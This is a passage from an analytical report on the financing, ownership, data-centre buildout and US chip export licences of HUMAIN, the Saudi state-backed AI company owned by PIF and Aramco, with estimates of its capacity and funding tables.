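This is a weak guide to what HUMAIN is really worth, mainly because Aramco is contributing AI, compute and digital assets as well as cash. If those assets are worth $1 billion, Aramco's total contribution is $3.6 billion and HUMAIN's implied value rises to about $7.3 billion. If they are worth $3 billion, the implied value is about $11.4 billion. Each extra $1 billion in assets adds about $2 billion to the implied value. Aramco's data centre with 19,000 Groq chips could make a noticeable difference by itself,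 if it is part of the transfer. The joint release gives only the 2026 cash contribution, so any later payments that Aramco has promised would raise the implied value further.

The price is also less informative than one between a seller who wants it high and a buyer who wants it low, because the state is the main owner on both sides. If Aramco had put in another $1 billion for the same 49%, it would still own 49% of that extra billion, and the other $510 million of value would pass to PIF. Private investors in Aramco would bear 2.5% of that loss, or about $13 million, and the rest would be a transfer within the state. The state therefore had little reason to care about the price, though Aramco's managers have to answer for its results and may well have bargained hard anyway.

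### Why PIF wants others to pay

PIF's pressure on its companies to take less state money comes amid "a cash squeeze and falling returns", according to *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026). This seems at first to conflict with PIF's results. PIF (2026) reported that its revenue rose 9% in 2025 to $120 billion and its net profit more than doubled to $17 billion. Its assets have grown from around $530 billion in 2021 to over $900 billion.

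PIF put $199 billion into new Saudi projects between 2021 and 2025, or about $40 billion a year. Even its improved 2025 profit would pay for less than half of that. The comparison is rough because profit isn't the same as cash, but PIF clearly has to find a lot of money elsewhere, by borrowing, selling assets or asking the government.

PIF has been borrowing in new ways, including its first green bond in euros and a new commercial paper programme for short-term borrowing, both mentioned in its 2025 results. It also acknowledged that some of its assets had lost value, partly because of market conditions and partly because it kept making long-term investments at home. Its total return has averaged 5.8% a year since 2017. Aramco's dividends fell from $124 billion in 2024 to $85.5 billion in 2025, according to Invezz. That means about $6 billion less a year for an owner with 16%, although PIF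 reported that dividends from its companies increased overall.

The joint release on HUMAIN presents Aramco's investment as part of PIF's 2026–2030 strategy. *PIF releases 2025 Annual Report* (Surbey, 2026), an email promoting the results, includes "unlocking the full potential of strategic assets" among the strategy's aims. Yazeed Al-Humied, the PIF deputy governor, said the deal was "further expanding private sector participation across our portfolio". That is a strange description of a sale to a company that is 97.5% state-owned, unless he meant later investors or suppliers.

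Aramco can afford HUMAIN much more easily than PIF can. Its free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and investing in it) was $28.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026). The $2.6 billion for HUMAIN equals about eight days of that cash flow. The government's budget was weaker. Aramco's net income rose 34.2% in the first nine months of the year, to $101.5 billion, but government oil revenue fell slightly in those months and dropped about 23% in the third quarter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026).

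The deal reduces how much money HUMAIN needs from PIF, but not how much it needs from the Saudi state as a whole. If Aramco had distributed the same $2.6 billion as a dividend, about $2.1 billion would have gone to the government and $0.4 billion to PIF.

### State money and private money

HUMAIN's next financing also came from the state. Eight days after the Aramco deal closed, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported agreements worth 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state fund chaired by the economy minister. HUMAIN will use the money to buy graphics chips and build substations and grid connections.

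The agreements follow a January 2026 framework in which the two sides outlined up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts of data centres, or $4.8 million per megawatt. At Amin's average of $11–12 million per megawatt, Infra's money would cover at most 40–44% of the cost of the buildings, and a smaller share of the total once chips are included, leaving others to provide the rest.

HUMAIN hopes some of this money will be private. It wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund from global and local investors for another round of data centres, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cites. The local investors could include more state bodies, so the fund might not be wholly private.

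| Source of money | Amount | State or private | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF's funding as founder | Not stated | State | PIF has funded HUMAIN since May 2025 |
| Aramco's cash | About $2.6 billion | State, except for Aramco's small private shareholding | Due during 2026 |
| Aramco's AI, compute and digital assets | Not stated | As above | Part of the November 2026 deal |
| Infra | $667 million | State | Agreements signed |
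| Rest of the January framework with Infra | Up to about $530 million | State | Possible |
| Data-centre fund | $2.5 billion | Private, perhaps with some state investors | Planned |
| Stock-market listing | Not set | Mainly private | Planned by 2029 |

Aramco's cash and the signed Infra agreements total about $3.3 billion, almost all of it from the state. All the private money in the table is still to come.

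The amounts are also small compared with HUMAIN's plans. If shareholders supply 30% of the $33–36 billion needed for 3 gigawatts, as Amin would like, they would contribute $10–11 billion, and Aramco's cash would cover about a quarter of that. The other 70% would be $23–25 billion, of which Infra's $667 million is less than 3%. Infra is a "third party" only in the sense that it doesn't own shares in HUMAIN.

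Most of the third-party money will probably be debt. Hancock reports an Alvarez & Marsal estimate that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030 if the country builds about half of its announced data centres. The firm estimates that $32 billion of this would be borrowed, or about three-quarters, which is close to Amin's 70%.

Customers that buy their own chips also save HUMAIN a very large expense, and its owners give up nothing.

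HUMAIN also plans to invest in other companies. It outlined a $10 billion venture capital fund in 2025, and Amin has since said that the fund could be larger when it launches, possibly by the end of 2026. A separate vehicle, Humain Limitless, will back AI companies inside Saudi Arabia. Unless outsiders put up most of the money, these investments will compete with the data centres for cash when PIF is asking its companies to be careful.

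Nobody can tell from the announcements how well HUMAIN is doing. PIF and Aramco gave no figures for its revenue, profits, losses or total debt when they closed their deal, and Hancock's article on HUMAIN's financing has none either. Aramco must publish accounts, but it has about $680 billion in assets and might report a company as small as HUMAIN only as part of a larger total.

### Listing a half-built company

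Amin first described his plan for a stock-market listing in October 2025. "In three to four years, this company needs to be listed," he said, according to Issa in Arabian Business. That would put the listing between late 2028 and late 2029. He hoped to list the shares in Saudi Arabia and on Nasdaq in New York.

The team he began hiring in September 2026 will have to test HUMAIN's strategy and work out how to present the company to investors, Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported. The offering still has no firm timetable or size, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

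The main difficulty is the timing that Davis of Alvarez & Marsal warned about. HUMAIN has talked about reaching more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Even if it has 3 gigawatts running when it lists, at least half the work would remain and would cost another $33 billion or more at today's prices.

Suppose new investors buy 10% of HUMAIN at the listing. A few years later, the company needs more money and issues new shares, which make up a quarter of the enlarged total. If the investors don't buy any of them, their stake shrinks from 10% to 7.5%. They needn't lose money if the new shares sell at a good price and the new data centres are profitable. But they can't know that in 2029, so they will probably want a lower price at the listing. HUMAIN could borrow instead, but lenders have to be paid before shareholders get anything.

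Waiting until the data centres are full of paying customers would probably bring a better price, but the existing owners would have to finance the most expensive years themselves, which PIF is trying to avoid.

War makes outside investors harder to attract. In early March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Hancock describes these as the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt the data centres of a major American technology company. HUMAIN told Bloomberg that its construction is still on schedule. But private investors can fund data centres in a safer country, while the Saudi state wants them in Saudi Arabia and has to accept the risk. This is probably a better argument for state ownership than cheap land or quick permits, which a government can also offer to private companies.

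A listing would also force PIF to decide how much it cares about its majority, since it holds only 51%. If HUMAIN sold new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, PIF's direct stake would fall to 45.9% and Aramco's to 44.1%. Any issue of new shares larger than about 2% would take PIF below half, unless it bought some of them. Without a majority, PIF might lose its legal power to exempt HUMAIN from parts of the Companies Law.

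PIF could keep its 51% if Aramco sold some of its existing shares instead, but the proceeds would then go to Aramco, and HUMAIN would get no money for its data centres. PIF could also keep control through shares with unequal voting rights, if the stock exchanges and investors accepted them.

The state as a whole has much more room for dilution than PIF does. If new shares made up 10% of the enlarged company, the state would still own about 89%, counting its indirect holdings. Private investors would own as much as the state only if new shares made up almost half of the company.

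### A lasting owner or a first stage?

By the test set out earlier, this record counts against the view that state ownership is only a first stage. If the state were making way for private investors, they should be supplying a growing share of the new money. So far, the new money has come from a state-controlled oil company and an infrastructure fund chaired by a minister.

Kornai's soft budget constraint makes the pattern more worrying. PIF wants HUMAIN to rely on it less, but HUMAIN's managers have now seen that other parts of the state will pay when PIF would rather not. Pressure from PIF won't do much to discipline them if they can get money from another state body.

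A more innocent explanation for the Aramco deal is that PIF and Aramco both had AI businesses and it made sense to combine them. They agreed on the outline in October 2025, about six months before PIF approved its new strategy and before the attacks on Gulf data centres, so the deal doesn't look like a rescue. The deal may even help with a later sale. HUMAIN now has a second large shareholder to satisfy, and Amin has begun to prepare for investors who will want to see the accounts.

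The view that state ownership can last holds up better, but mostly because nothing has tested it yet. No private buyer is reported to have offered a good price for HUMAIN's shares and been refused. Without revenue figures, it is also impossible to tell whether HUMAIN could survive on customers outside the government. The record does show that the Saudi state has a lot of patient capital, much of it in Aramco rather than in the fund that started HUMAIN.

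Aramco is also the best guide to what a listing might change. Its shares have traded on the Saudi exchange since December 2019, and almost seven years later the state still owns about 97.5% of them. Having private shareholders didn't stop Aramco from investing $2.6 billion in another state company at a price outsiders can't check. If HUMAIN follows the same path, full state ownership will end around 2029, but the state will still choose who runs the company.

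The $2.5 billion data-centre fund should provide an earlier test than the listing. Its investors might get shares in HUMAIN, or they might only get an interest in particular buildings, which would leave the company's ownership unchanged. If private investors put in most of the money without a promise from PIF to cover their losses, that would be the first good evidence that HUMAIN can pay its way without the state.

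## How much computing capacity HUMAIN has built

By autumn 2026 HUMAIN probably had 30 to 40 megawatts of AI computing in operation, a little over 1% of the 3 gigawatts it plans for 2030. This range is an estimate because HUMAIN announces many plans but gives few figures for what is already running.

### What is running

The only exact figure is for a cloud service that uses NVIDIA chips. When HUMAIN launched the service on 1 September 2026, it had 1.1 megawatts of capacity and customers were using more than 90% of it, according to Ismail's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026). This high usage is weak evidence that demand exceeds supply, because 1.1 megawatts is enough for only a few hundred of these chips and the Saudi Ministry of Commerce was among the first customers. Middle East AI News, however, took the usage as confirmation of excess demand.

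A second, larger cluster uses chips from AMD, an American rival of NVIDIA. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that the cluster was serving customers, but did not give its capacity in megawatts. Middle East AI News reported that Amin expected HUMAIN to deploy 13,000 of the chips during 2026. Each chip can draw up to 1,400 watts, so the chips alone would need up to about 18 megawatts.

A data centre also needs power for networking, cooling and other equipment. Two of HUMAIN's plans suggest the total per chip. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports a plan for 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. Techstrong IT describes a planned 250-megawatt data centre that could give the American cloud company Together AI 120,000 chips. These plans work out at 3.1 and 2.1 kilowatts per chip, so 13,000 AMD chips would need about 27–40 megawatts in all.

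The estimate leaves out the Groq chips in Dammam, whose power use is unclear, and a first batch of 7,000 chips that HUMAIN planned to deliver to Together AI by November. That batch would add about 15 megawatts if it arrived on time.

Saudi Arabia had a total of 467 megawatts of data centre capacity in early 2026. The world's largest operating AI data centre, xAI's privately owned Colossus 2 in the United States, had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power (the power available to computing equipment) in September, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is about twice the capacity of all Saudi data centres and more than 20 times HUMAIN's known capacity.

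HUMAIN had hoped to be further along. In August 2025 it planned to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with an initial capacity of up to 100 megawatts, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025). Its joint venture with AMD and the American networking company Cisco was also due to start with 100 megawatts in 2026, according to Chambers' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). AMD now expects the venture's next phase, of up to 250 megawatts, to start coming online in the second half of 2027.

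Some of HUMAIN's buildings may have spare power for chips that haven't arrived, so construction could be less delayed than it appears from the chip numbers. Delays are also common in large building projects. But so far there is little sign that state ownership has helped HUMAIN build unusually fast.

### What is being built

HUMAIN and DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, have begun building a data centre at Oxagon, the industrial city of the NEOM project on the Red Sea. They expect the first 100 megawatts in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). DataVolt plans 1.5 gigawatts for the whole campus, but HUMAIN's agreement covers only 100 megawatts of the 360-megawatt first phase, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026).

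In Riyadh, HUMAIN is working with center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecom company stc, on a 50-megawatt site. Contractors have won a contract worth about $200 million to build the first 16.2 megawatts, which should take 16 months, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). HUMAIN has also expanded a contract with the Saudi technology company Al-Moammar Information Systems from 50 to 250 megawatts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026). Al-Moammar will design and build the extra capacity in phases.

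HUMAIN's largest plan is a 6-gigawatt campus at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh. MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026) describes a 24-square-kilometre site with six 1-gigawatt plots. HUMAIN chose an infrastructure contractor in September, under an arrangement that involves the contractor during the design stage, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). In October HUMAIN was still seeking bids to build a 100-megawatt facility at Al-Saad, with an option for another 100 megawatts, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

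The table lists these projects alongside HUMAIN's main agreements with chip suppliers and customers. The rows overlap, so adding them up would give a misleading total.

| Stage | Project and site | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | NVIDIA cloud, Saudi Arabia | 1.1 MW | September 2026 |
| Operating | AMD cluster, Saudi Arabia | About 27–40 MW with all 13,000 chips (estimate) | Live since August 2026 |
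| Under construction | Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | Due in 2028 |
| Contract awarded | Riyadh, with center3 | 16.2 MW, later 50 MW | First part due in early 2028 |
| Contract awarded | Al-Moammar data centres | 250 MW | Expanded in August 2026 |
| Out to tender | Al-Saad, first facility | 100 MW, perhaps 200 MW | October 2026 |
| Partly financed | Framework with Infra, the state infrastructure fund | 250 MW | $667 million signed in November 2026 |
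| Announced | Expansion of the NVIDIA cloud | 35.1 MW in total | Mid-2027 |
| Announced | Further NVIDIA chips | 84 MW | Late 2026 and 2027 |
| Announced | Original NVIDIA partnership | Up to 500 MW | Over five years from May 2025 |
| Announced | AMD and Cisco venture | 250 MW, then up to 1 GW | From late 2027; 1 GW by 2030 |
| Announced | Together AI | 250 MW | 2027 |
| Announced | Qualcomm chips | 200 MW | Starting in 2026 |
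| Announced | xAI | At least 500 MW | Agreed in November 2025 |
| Announced | Whole center3 venture | 250 MW, then up to 1 GW | Agreed in December 2025 |
| Announced | Whole Al-Saad campus | 6 GW | Two phases |

At least two of the announcements certainly overlap. In May 2025, NVIDIA announced that its partnership with HUMAIN would begin with 18,000 chips. In November, HUMAIN and xAI announced that they would jointly launch a cluster of about 18,000 chips, which was the same cluster announced earlier that year, according to the release in TechAfrica News (2025).

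HUMAIN's agreements with chip companies total about 1.7 gigawatts: 500 megawatts from NVIDIA, 1,000 from AMD and 200 from Qualcomm. Covington (2025), Qualcomm's law firm, describes the Qualcomm agreement. The agreements for the buildings that will house these chips have their own megawatt figures, and adding those to the chip figures would count the same capacity twice.

The figure of 250 megawatts is especially confusing because it appears in five places: the Infra financing, the Al-Moammar contract, the first phase with center3, the next phase with AMD and Cisco, and the Together AI deal. These add up to 1,250 megawatts if they are all different data centres, but a loan, a building contract, a chip order and a customer can all belong to the same one. The total is probably at least 500 megawatts, because Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* treats the AMD and Together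 AI agreements as separate deals, and Together AI describes its data centre as new.

### Why the 2030 targets differ

In August 2025 Semafor reported that HUMAIN planned 1.9 gigawatts of "new data center capacity" by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. HUMAIN was still using those targets in September 2026, when Hancock described them as "AI computing capacity across Saudi Arabia". The November release from PIF and Aramco, which Abdel Azim reproduced, lists 3 gigawatts of "AI data centre capacity" by 2030. That figure appears only in the company description near the end, with no explanation for the increase. The 2034 figure varies between 6 and 6.6 gigawatts, which looks like rounding.

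The gap between the two targets for 2030 probably doesn't come from measuring different things. If 1.9 gigawatts counted only computing equipment and 3 gigawatts counted whole sites, cooling and other overheads would use 37% of the electricity, which would be wasteful for new data centres, even in the Saudi heat. The word "new" in the older target can't explain the gap either, because existing Aramco data centres would have to supply the missing 1.1 gigawatts, and the entire kingdom had less than half of that.

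Another possibility is that the two targets cover different places. The older target was for Saudi Arabia, while the November release does not tie the 3 gigawatts to any country. HUMAIN and NVIDIA have already agreed to divide a planned 600,000 chips between Saudi Arabia and the United States. The simplest explanation, though, is that HUMAIN became more ambitious when Aramco joined, bringing cash and its own data centres.

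Both targets are well above what others expect for the whole country. The national target is 1.5 gigawatts by 2030, according to IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a commentary distributed by newswire. Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) reports a forecast of 1 gigawatt. S&P Global counted 222 megawatts of IT power in early 2025 and another 760 planned by 2030, for a total of about 1 gigawatt. HUMAIN is therefore aiming for about three times the capacity in these forecasts, which cover every operator in the kingdom, including Amazon.

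### How fast HUMAIN would have to grow

If HUMAIN has 40 megawatts running at the end of 2026, it would have to multiply its capacity by 75 in four years to reach 3,000 megawatts by the end of 2030. Capacity would have to nearly triple every year (the fourth root of 75 is about 2.9). The second row of the table below shows the slower growth needed if HUMAIN already has much more capacity running than is publicly known.

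| Running at the end of 2026 | Yearly growth to reach 1.9 GW | Yearly growth to reach 3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 2.6 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 MW | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |

Saudi data-centre capacity grew from 68 megawatts at the end of 2021 to 440 at the end of 2025, multiplying by about 1.6 each year. A small company can grow faster than that for a while, since one new building can double its capacity, but the amount HUMAIN has to build is a bigger obstacle. To go from 40 to 3,000 megawatts, it would have to add an average of 740 megawatts a year, which is roughly another Colossus 2 every 15 months. That is 185 megawatts a quarter, compared with the 27 that the whole kingdom added in the first quarter of 2026.

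If we also assume that every project in the table due to open by the end of 2028 opens on time, that all the Qualcomm chips arrive by then, and that nothing overlaps, HUMAIN would have a little under 1 gigawatt at that point. It would need to add more than 2 gigawatts in the next two years to reach the new target, or about 0.9 gigawatts to reach the old one. The old target looks very ambitious but conceivable. The new one depends on the Al-Saad campus, xAI's site or other large projects opening very quickly at the end of the decade.

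### What the state can speed up

The state's clearest contribution is land with access to power. When HUMAIN spoke to Semafor in August 2025, it had secured electricity for only one 100-megawatt data centre. By early 2026, government bodies had found the 211 plots that Amin described to Fierce Network. At Oxagon the land comes from NEOM, another PIF company, and the site already has industrial zoning and undersea cables to Europe and Africa. A private developer might have to negotiate separately for land, zoning and cable access.

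Saudi Arabia also generates plenty of electricity. Running 3 gigawatts continuously would take about 26 terawatt-hours a year. Saudi customers used 160.5 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2025, according to IT Business Net, so HUMAIN would need roughly 8% of the country's yearly consumption at that rate.

Getting that electricity to a particular building is harder. The grid operator has to study the connection, expand substations and test the finished system. In early 2026 there were tenders for two substations and a supply point of 2,000 megavolt-amperes, which could serve at most 2 gigawatts. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive, according to IT Business Net, so if HUMAIN ordered one in mid-2026, it might not arrive until mid-2030. The state can approve a substation quickly and order its transformers early, but it can't do much about the manufacturers' backlog.

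Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues also warn in *AI and Energy*, a study from a Saudi energy research centre, that rapid building could create local bottlenecks on the grid.

Cheap power probably saves less than Amin's estimate of 20–30% implies. Commercial electricity in Saudi Arabia costs 30–50% less than the world average, according to the consultancy Roland Berger, cited by Middle East Eye. The original AMD agreement allowed up to $10 billion for 500 megawatts (AMD, 2025), or $20 million per megawatt. If electricity elsewhere costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a megawatt constantly for five years adds $4.4 million, for a total of about $24 million. Saudi prices would cut that total by $1.3–2.2 million, or 5–9%. If electricity elsewhere costs 20 cents, the saving would be 9–15%.

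The rest of Amin's saving would have to come from cheaper land, construction or financing. HUMAIN's building contracts don't look especially cheap. The Riyadh site with center3 costs about $12 million per megawatt and the Al-Saad facility about $10 million, compared with the industry average of $11–12 million that Amin gave. Alshehri and colleagues find that project costs in Saudi Arabia depend most on how fully operators use their data centres and how efficient the hardware is, and only moderately on electricity prices.

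The state can use some of the capacity itself, as the Ministry of Commerce has begun to do. The communications ministry signed an AI infrastructure agreement with HUMAIN in September, but the notice from MCIT (2026) describes studies and investment opportunities and mentions no order for computing. In August 2025, only about 1% of HUMAIN's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor. Most of the large commitments since then are also foreign, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

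Saudi ministries would have to use vastly more AI to fill even a tenth of 3 gigawatts. Foreign customers can choose other countries, and the chips they want need American export licences, so the Saudi government can't arrange this part of the expansion by itself.

Financing is also a constraint. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that AI and cloud projects may need $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, and Saudi banks probably won't want to lend that much on their own, according to Semafor's 2026 article. Foreign partners could help. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reports that AirTrunk, a data-centre developer owned by Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, has announced a partnership with HUMAIN that starts with about $3 billion. At average building costs, that would pay for about 250–270 megawatts of capacity, excluding the cost of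 chips.

State ownership has therefore helped HUMAIN find sites faster than it has helped the company open data centres. That may change once the substations are ready, because HUMAIN could then power one building after another from the same supply.

### The war with Iran

Hancock reports that after the drone strikes in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, Amazon expected repairs to take a long time and had to move its customers' work to data centres in other regions.

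Amazon could do this because it has data centres around the world. HUMAIN would find it much harder while nearly all its capacity is in one country. Nervous customers may prefer Oxagon, which is on the opposite side of the kingdom from Dammam, a city on the Gulf coast close to Bahrain. The Al-Saad campus would put 6 gigawatts on one site, which makes it cheaper to supply with power but means that one successful attack could interrupt a large part of HUMAIN's business.

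HUMAIN said in September that its timeline remained on track. This is difficult to check because the statement referred to targets for 2030 and 2034, and a company can miss its early dates and still hope to catch up. HUMAIN has kept signing agreements. Since the strikes it has announced the Together AI data centre and the start of construction at Oxagon, where the cloud company Nebius may take up to half of the first 100 megawatts. The Nebius agreement is only preliminary, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Some investors also remain willing to fund projects in the region. Five months after the strikes, the American investment firm KKR set aside part of a large infrastructure fund for technology projects in the Gulf, Semafor reported.

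The war could still slow HUMAIN down by raising its borrowing costs. On $32 billion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest costs $320 million a year.

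## American partners and export licences

PIF and Aramco can appoint HUMAIN's managers and approve its spending, but they can't decide alone what it runs. Nearly all of its AI chips come from American companies, which need the US government's permission to ship them to Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN has also promised much of its future capacity to American customers, who will choose what to run on it.

### What each partner gives

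NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Groq supply HUMAIN with chips. The AI developers xAI and Cohere want to use its data centres, as do the cloud companies Together AI and Nebius. AirTrunk brings money and experience of building data centres. Amazon is both HUMAIN's partner in one Riyadh project and its competitor for Saudi cloud customers.

| Partner | Agreement | How firm it is | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
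| NVIDIA | November 2025: up to 600,000 chips over three years | A plan with no minimum | The 1.1 MW cloud |
| AMD | May 2025: up to $10 billion for 500 MW; November 2025: a joint venture with Cisco for up to 1 GW by 2030 | First cluster is running; later phases are targets | A cluster in use since August 2026 |
| Qualcomm | 2025: 200 MW, starting in 2026 | Terms not public | None known |
| Groq | Chips in Dammam | Already installed | In use by August 2025 |
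| Amazon | November 2025: 150,000 NVIDIA chips in Riyadh | Terms not public | None known |
| xAI | November 2025: at least 500 MW | Terms not public | None known |
| Together AI | 2026: 250 MW, starting with 7,000 chips | Terms not public | First chips due by November 2026 |
| Cohere | At least 50 MW | Has a minimum size; other terms not public | None known |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW at Oxagon | Preliminary | None before 2028 |
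| Unnamed American customer | October 2026: 50 MW by June 2027 | Needs final agreements | None yet |
| AirTrunk | 2025: a partnership starting with about $3 billion | Terms not public | None known |

The companies have published little of their contracts, so most of these agreements are hard to distinguish from statements of intent. A plan for "up to" 600,000 chips, for example, doesn't commit HUMAIN to buying any. The deal with Cohere, a Canadian developer, is a little firmer because HUMAIN will set aside "at least" 50 megawatts for Cohere's next models, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*.

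Even the 600,000 figure is imprecise. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* described a plan to buy that many chips, but Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* refers at one point to 600,000 of NVIDIA's "latest AI infrastructure technologies", which could include other equipment. The plan replaced one from May 2025 to install several hundred thousand chips in Saudi Arabia over five years. The new plan is faster, but some of the chips will go to the United States.

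In October 2026 HUMAIN announced a further 84 megawatts of NVIDIA chips. The first phase is 14 megawatts, or about 6,000 chips of the current Blackwell generation, according to EconoTimes. The second is 70 megawatts, or about 21,000 chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin. An unnamed American customer would get 50 megawatts of the second phase by June 2027, and HUMAIN's own cloud would get the other 20 a month or two later. HUMAIN did not make clear whether the 84 megawatts counted towards its earlier targets.

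Most of HUMAIN's own share of the capacity announced in October was probably already planned. In September the company had planned to expand its NVIDIA cloud from 1.1 to 35.1 megawatts by mid-2027, an increase of 34. If the 14-megawatt first phase is also for that cloud, it and the 20 megawatts of Rubin chips account for the whole increase, and only the 50 megawatts for the American customer were new in October.

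The largest named customer is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In its November 2025 release, HUMAIN described the data centres the two companies would develop together as xAI's first large deployment outside the United States. According to Kahn, Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, told investors that his company had brought this opportunity to Saudi Arabia. NVIDIA had an interest in doing so because it will supply the chips.

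HUMAIN announced in February 2026 that it had also invested $3 billion in xAI's Series E funding round shortly before Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI. HUMAIN's minority stake then became SpaceX shares. Unless it has sold them, HUMAIN is a small shareholder in xAI's parent company, so it is unlikely to have much influence over what xAI runs in Saudi Arabia.

Amazon's project is an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with 150,000 NVIDIA chips. AMD sells chips, invests in the joint venture and also helps HUMAIN find smaller customers. In August 2026, AMD and HUMAIN launched "AI in a Box", a ready-made system for companies new to AI (Arab News, *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access*, 2026).

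HUMAIN also wants to build in the United States with Global AI, an American infrastructure company. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN partners with Global AI for US data infrastructure* describes plans for an "air-gapped" site, meaning one cut off from outside networks.

### How the chip controls reached Saudi Arabia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export licences. It introduced the main controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 to limit China's access. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), partly because Chinese companies might otherwise have obtained the chips there.

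BIS sorts countries into groups. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. China is in D:5, for countries under an American arms embargo. Close allies, including NATO members, are in A:5. The rules require a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforces this only for a few groups, including D:4 and D:5. It exempts countries in those groups that are also in certain allied groups, as it explained in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). It also enforces the requirement for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. NVIDIA can therefore sell to a German company in Berlin without a licence, but needs one to sell to HUMAIN in Riyadh or to a Chinese company's branch in Berlin.

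BIS adopted this narrower policy on 13 May 2025, when the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have restricted chip exports to most of the world. NVIDIA announced its partnership with HUMAIN the same day. Chip exports to Saudi Arabia still required licences, however, and HUMAIN waited six months for an approval.

While HUMAIN waited for American approval, news reports could make its position seem more secure than it was. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reported that the company had "local regulatory approval" for NVIDIA's chips, but Saudi approval was easier to get than American approval. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the American approval came on 19 November, the day after a White House dinner for the crown prince.

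In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN and the Emirati AI company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance continuously.

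The department did not publish the requirements. In his memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman urged it to publish them so that chipmakers and data-centre operators could plan. He suggested that public standards cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries. He also asked for a fixed time between approval and delivery, because an AI chip is most valuable in the short time before a better one comes out.

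The missing details matter for HUMAIN's independence. If HUMAIN only had to provide guards and cameras, it could still choose its customers freely. But if it had to report each large customer to American officials or get their approval, they would have some power over its business.

The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have announced another approval for HUMAIN in the year since. It usually keeps individual licences confidential, so HUMAIN may have received more. The AMD cluster that opened in August 2026 must have had some form of permission, but its chips could count towards the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s already approved.

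### How far 35,000 chips go

The approved 35,000 chips are about 6% of the 600,000 in HUMAIN's plan with NVIDIA. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, or 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the approved chips would need about 70 megawatts and the full 600,000 would need 1.2 gigawatts. HUMAIN's October plan allots 14 megawatts to 6,000 Blackwell chips, or about 2.3 kilowatts each, which would raise the power needed for the approved chips to about 82 megawatts. Either total is about 4% of HUMAIN's older 2030 target of 1.9 gigawatts and less than 3% of the 3 gigawatts in the November 2026 release.

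The comparison makes the approval look a little smaller than it is, because chips that HUMAIN installs in the United States don't need an export licence. If half of the 600,000 chips went there, the approval would cover about 12% of the rest. HUMAIN and NVIDIA have not announced how many will go to the United States.

HUMAIN may already need more than its allowance of 35,000 chips. Its first cluster with xAI would take about 18,000, or about half of the allowance. AMD's deliveries for 2026 are another 13,000, the first batch for Together AI is 7,000, and the first phase of the October expansion is about 6,000. If none of these overlap, the total is about 44,000. The number counted against the allowance may differ, because AMD's chips need not count one for one and a customer such as xAI might obtain its own licence.

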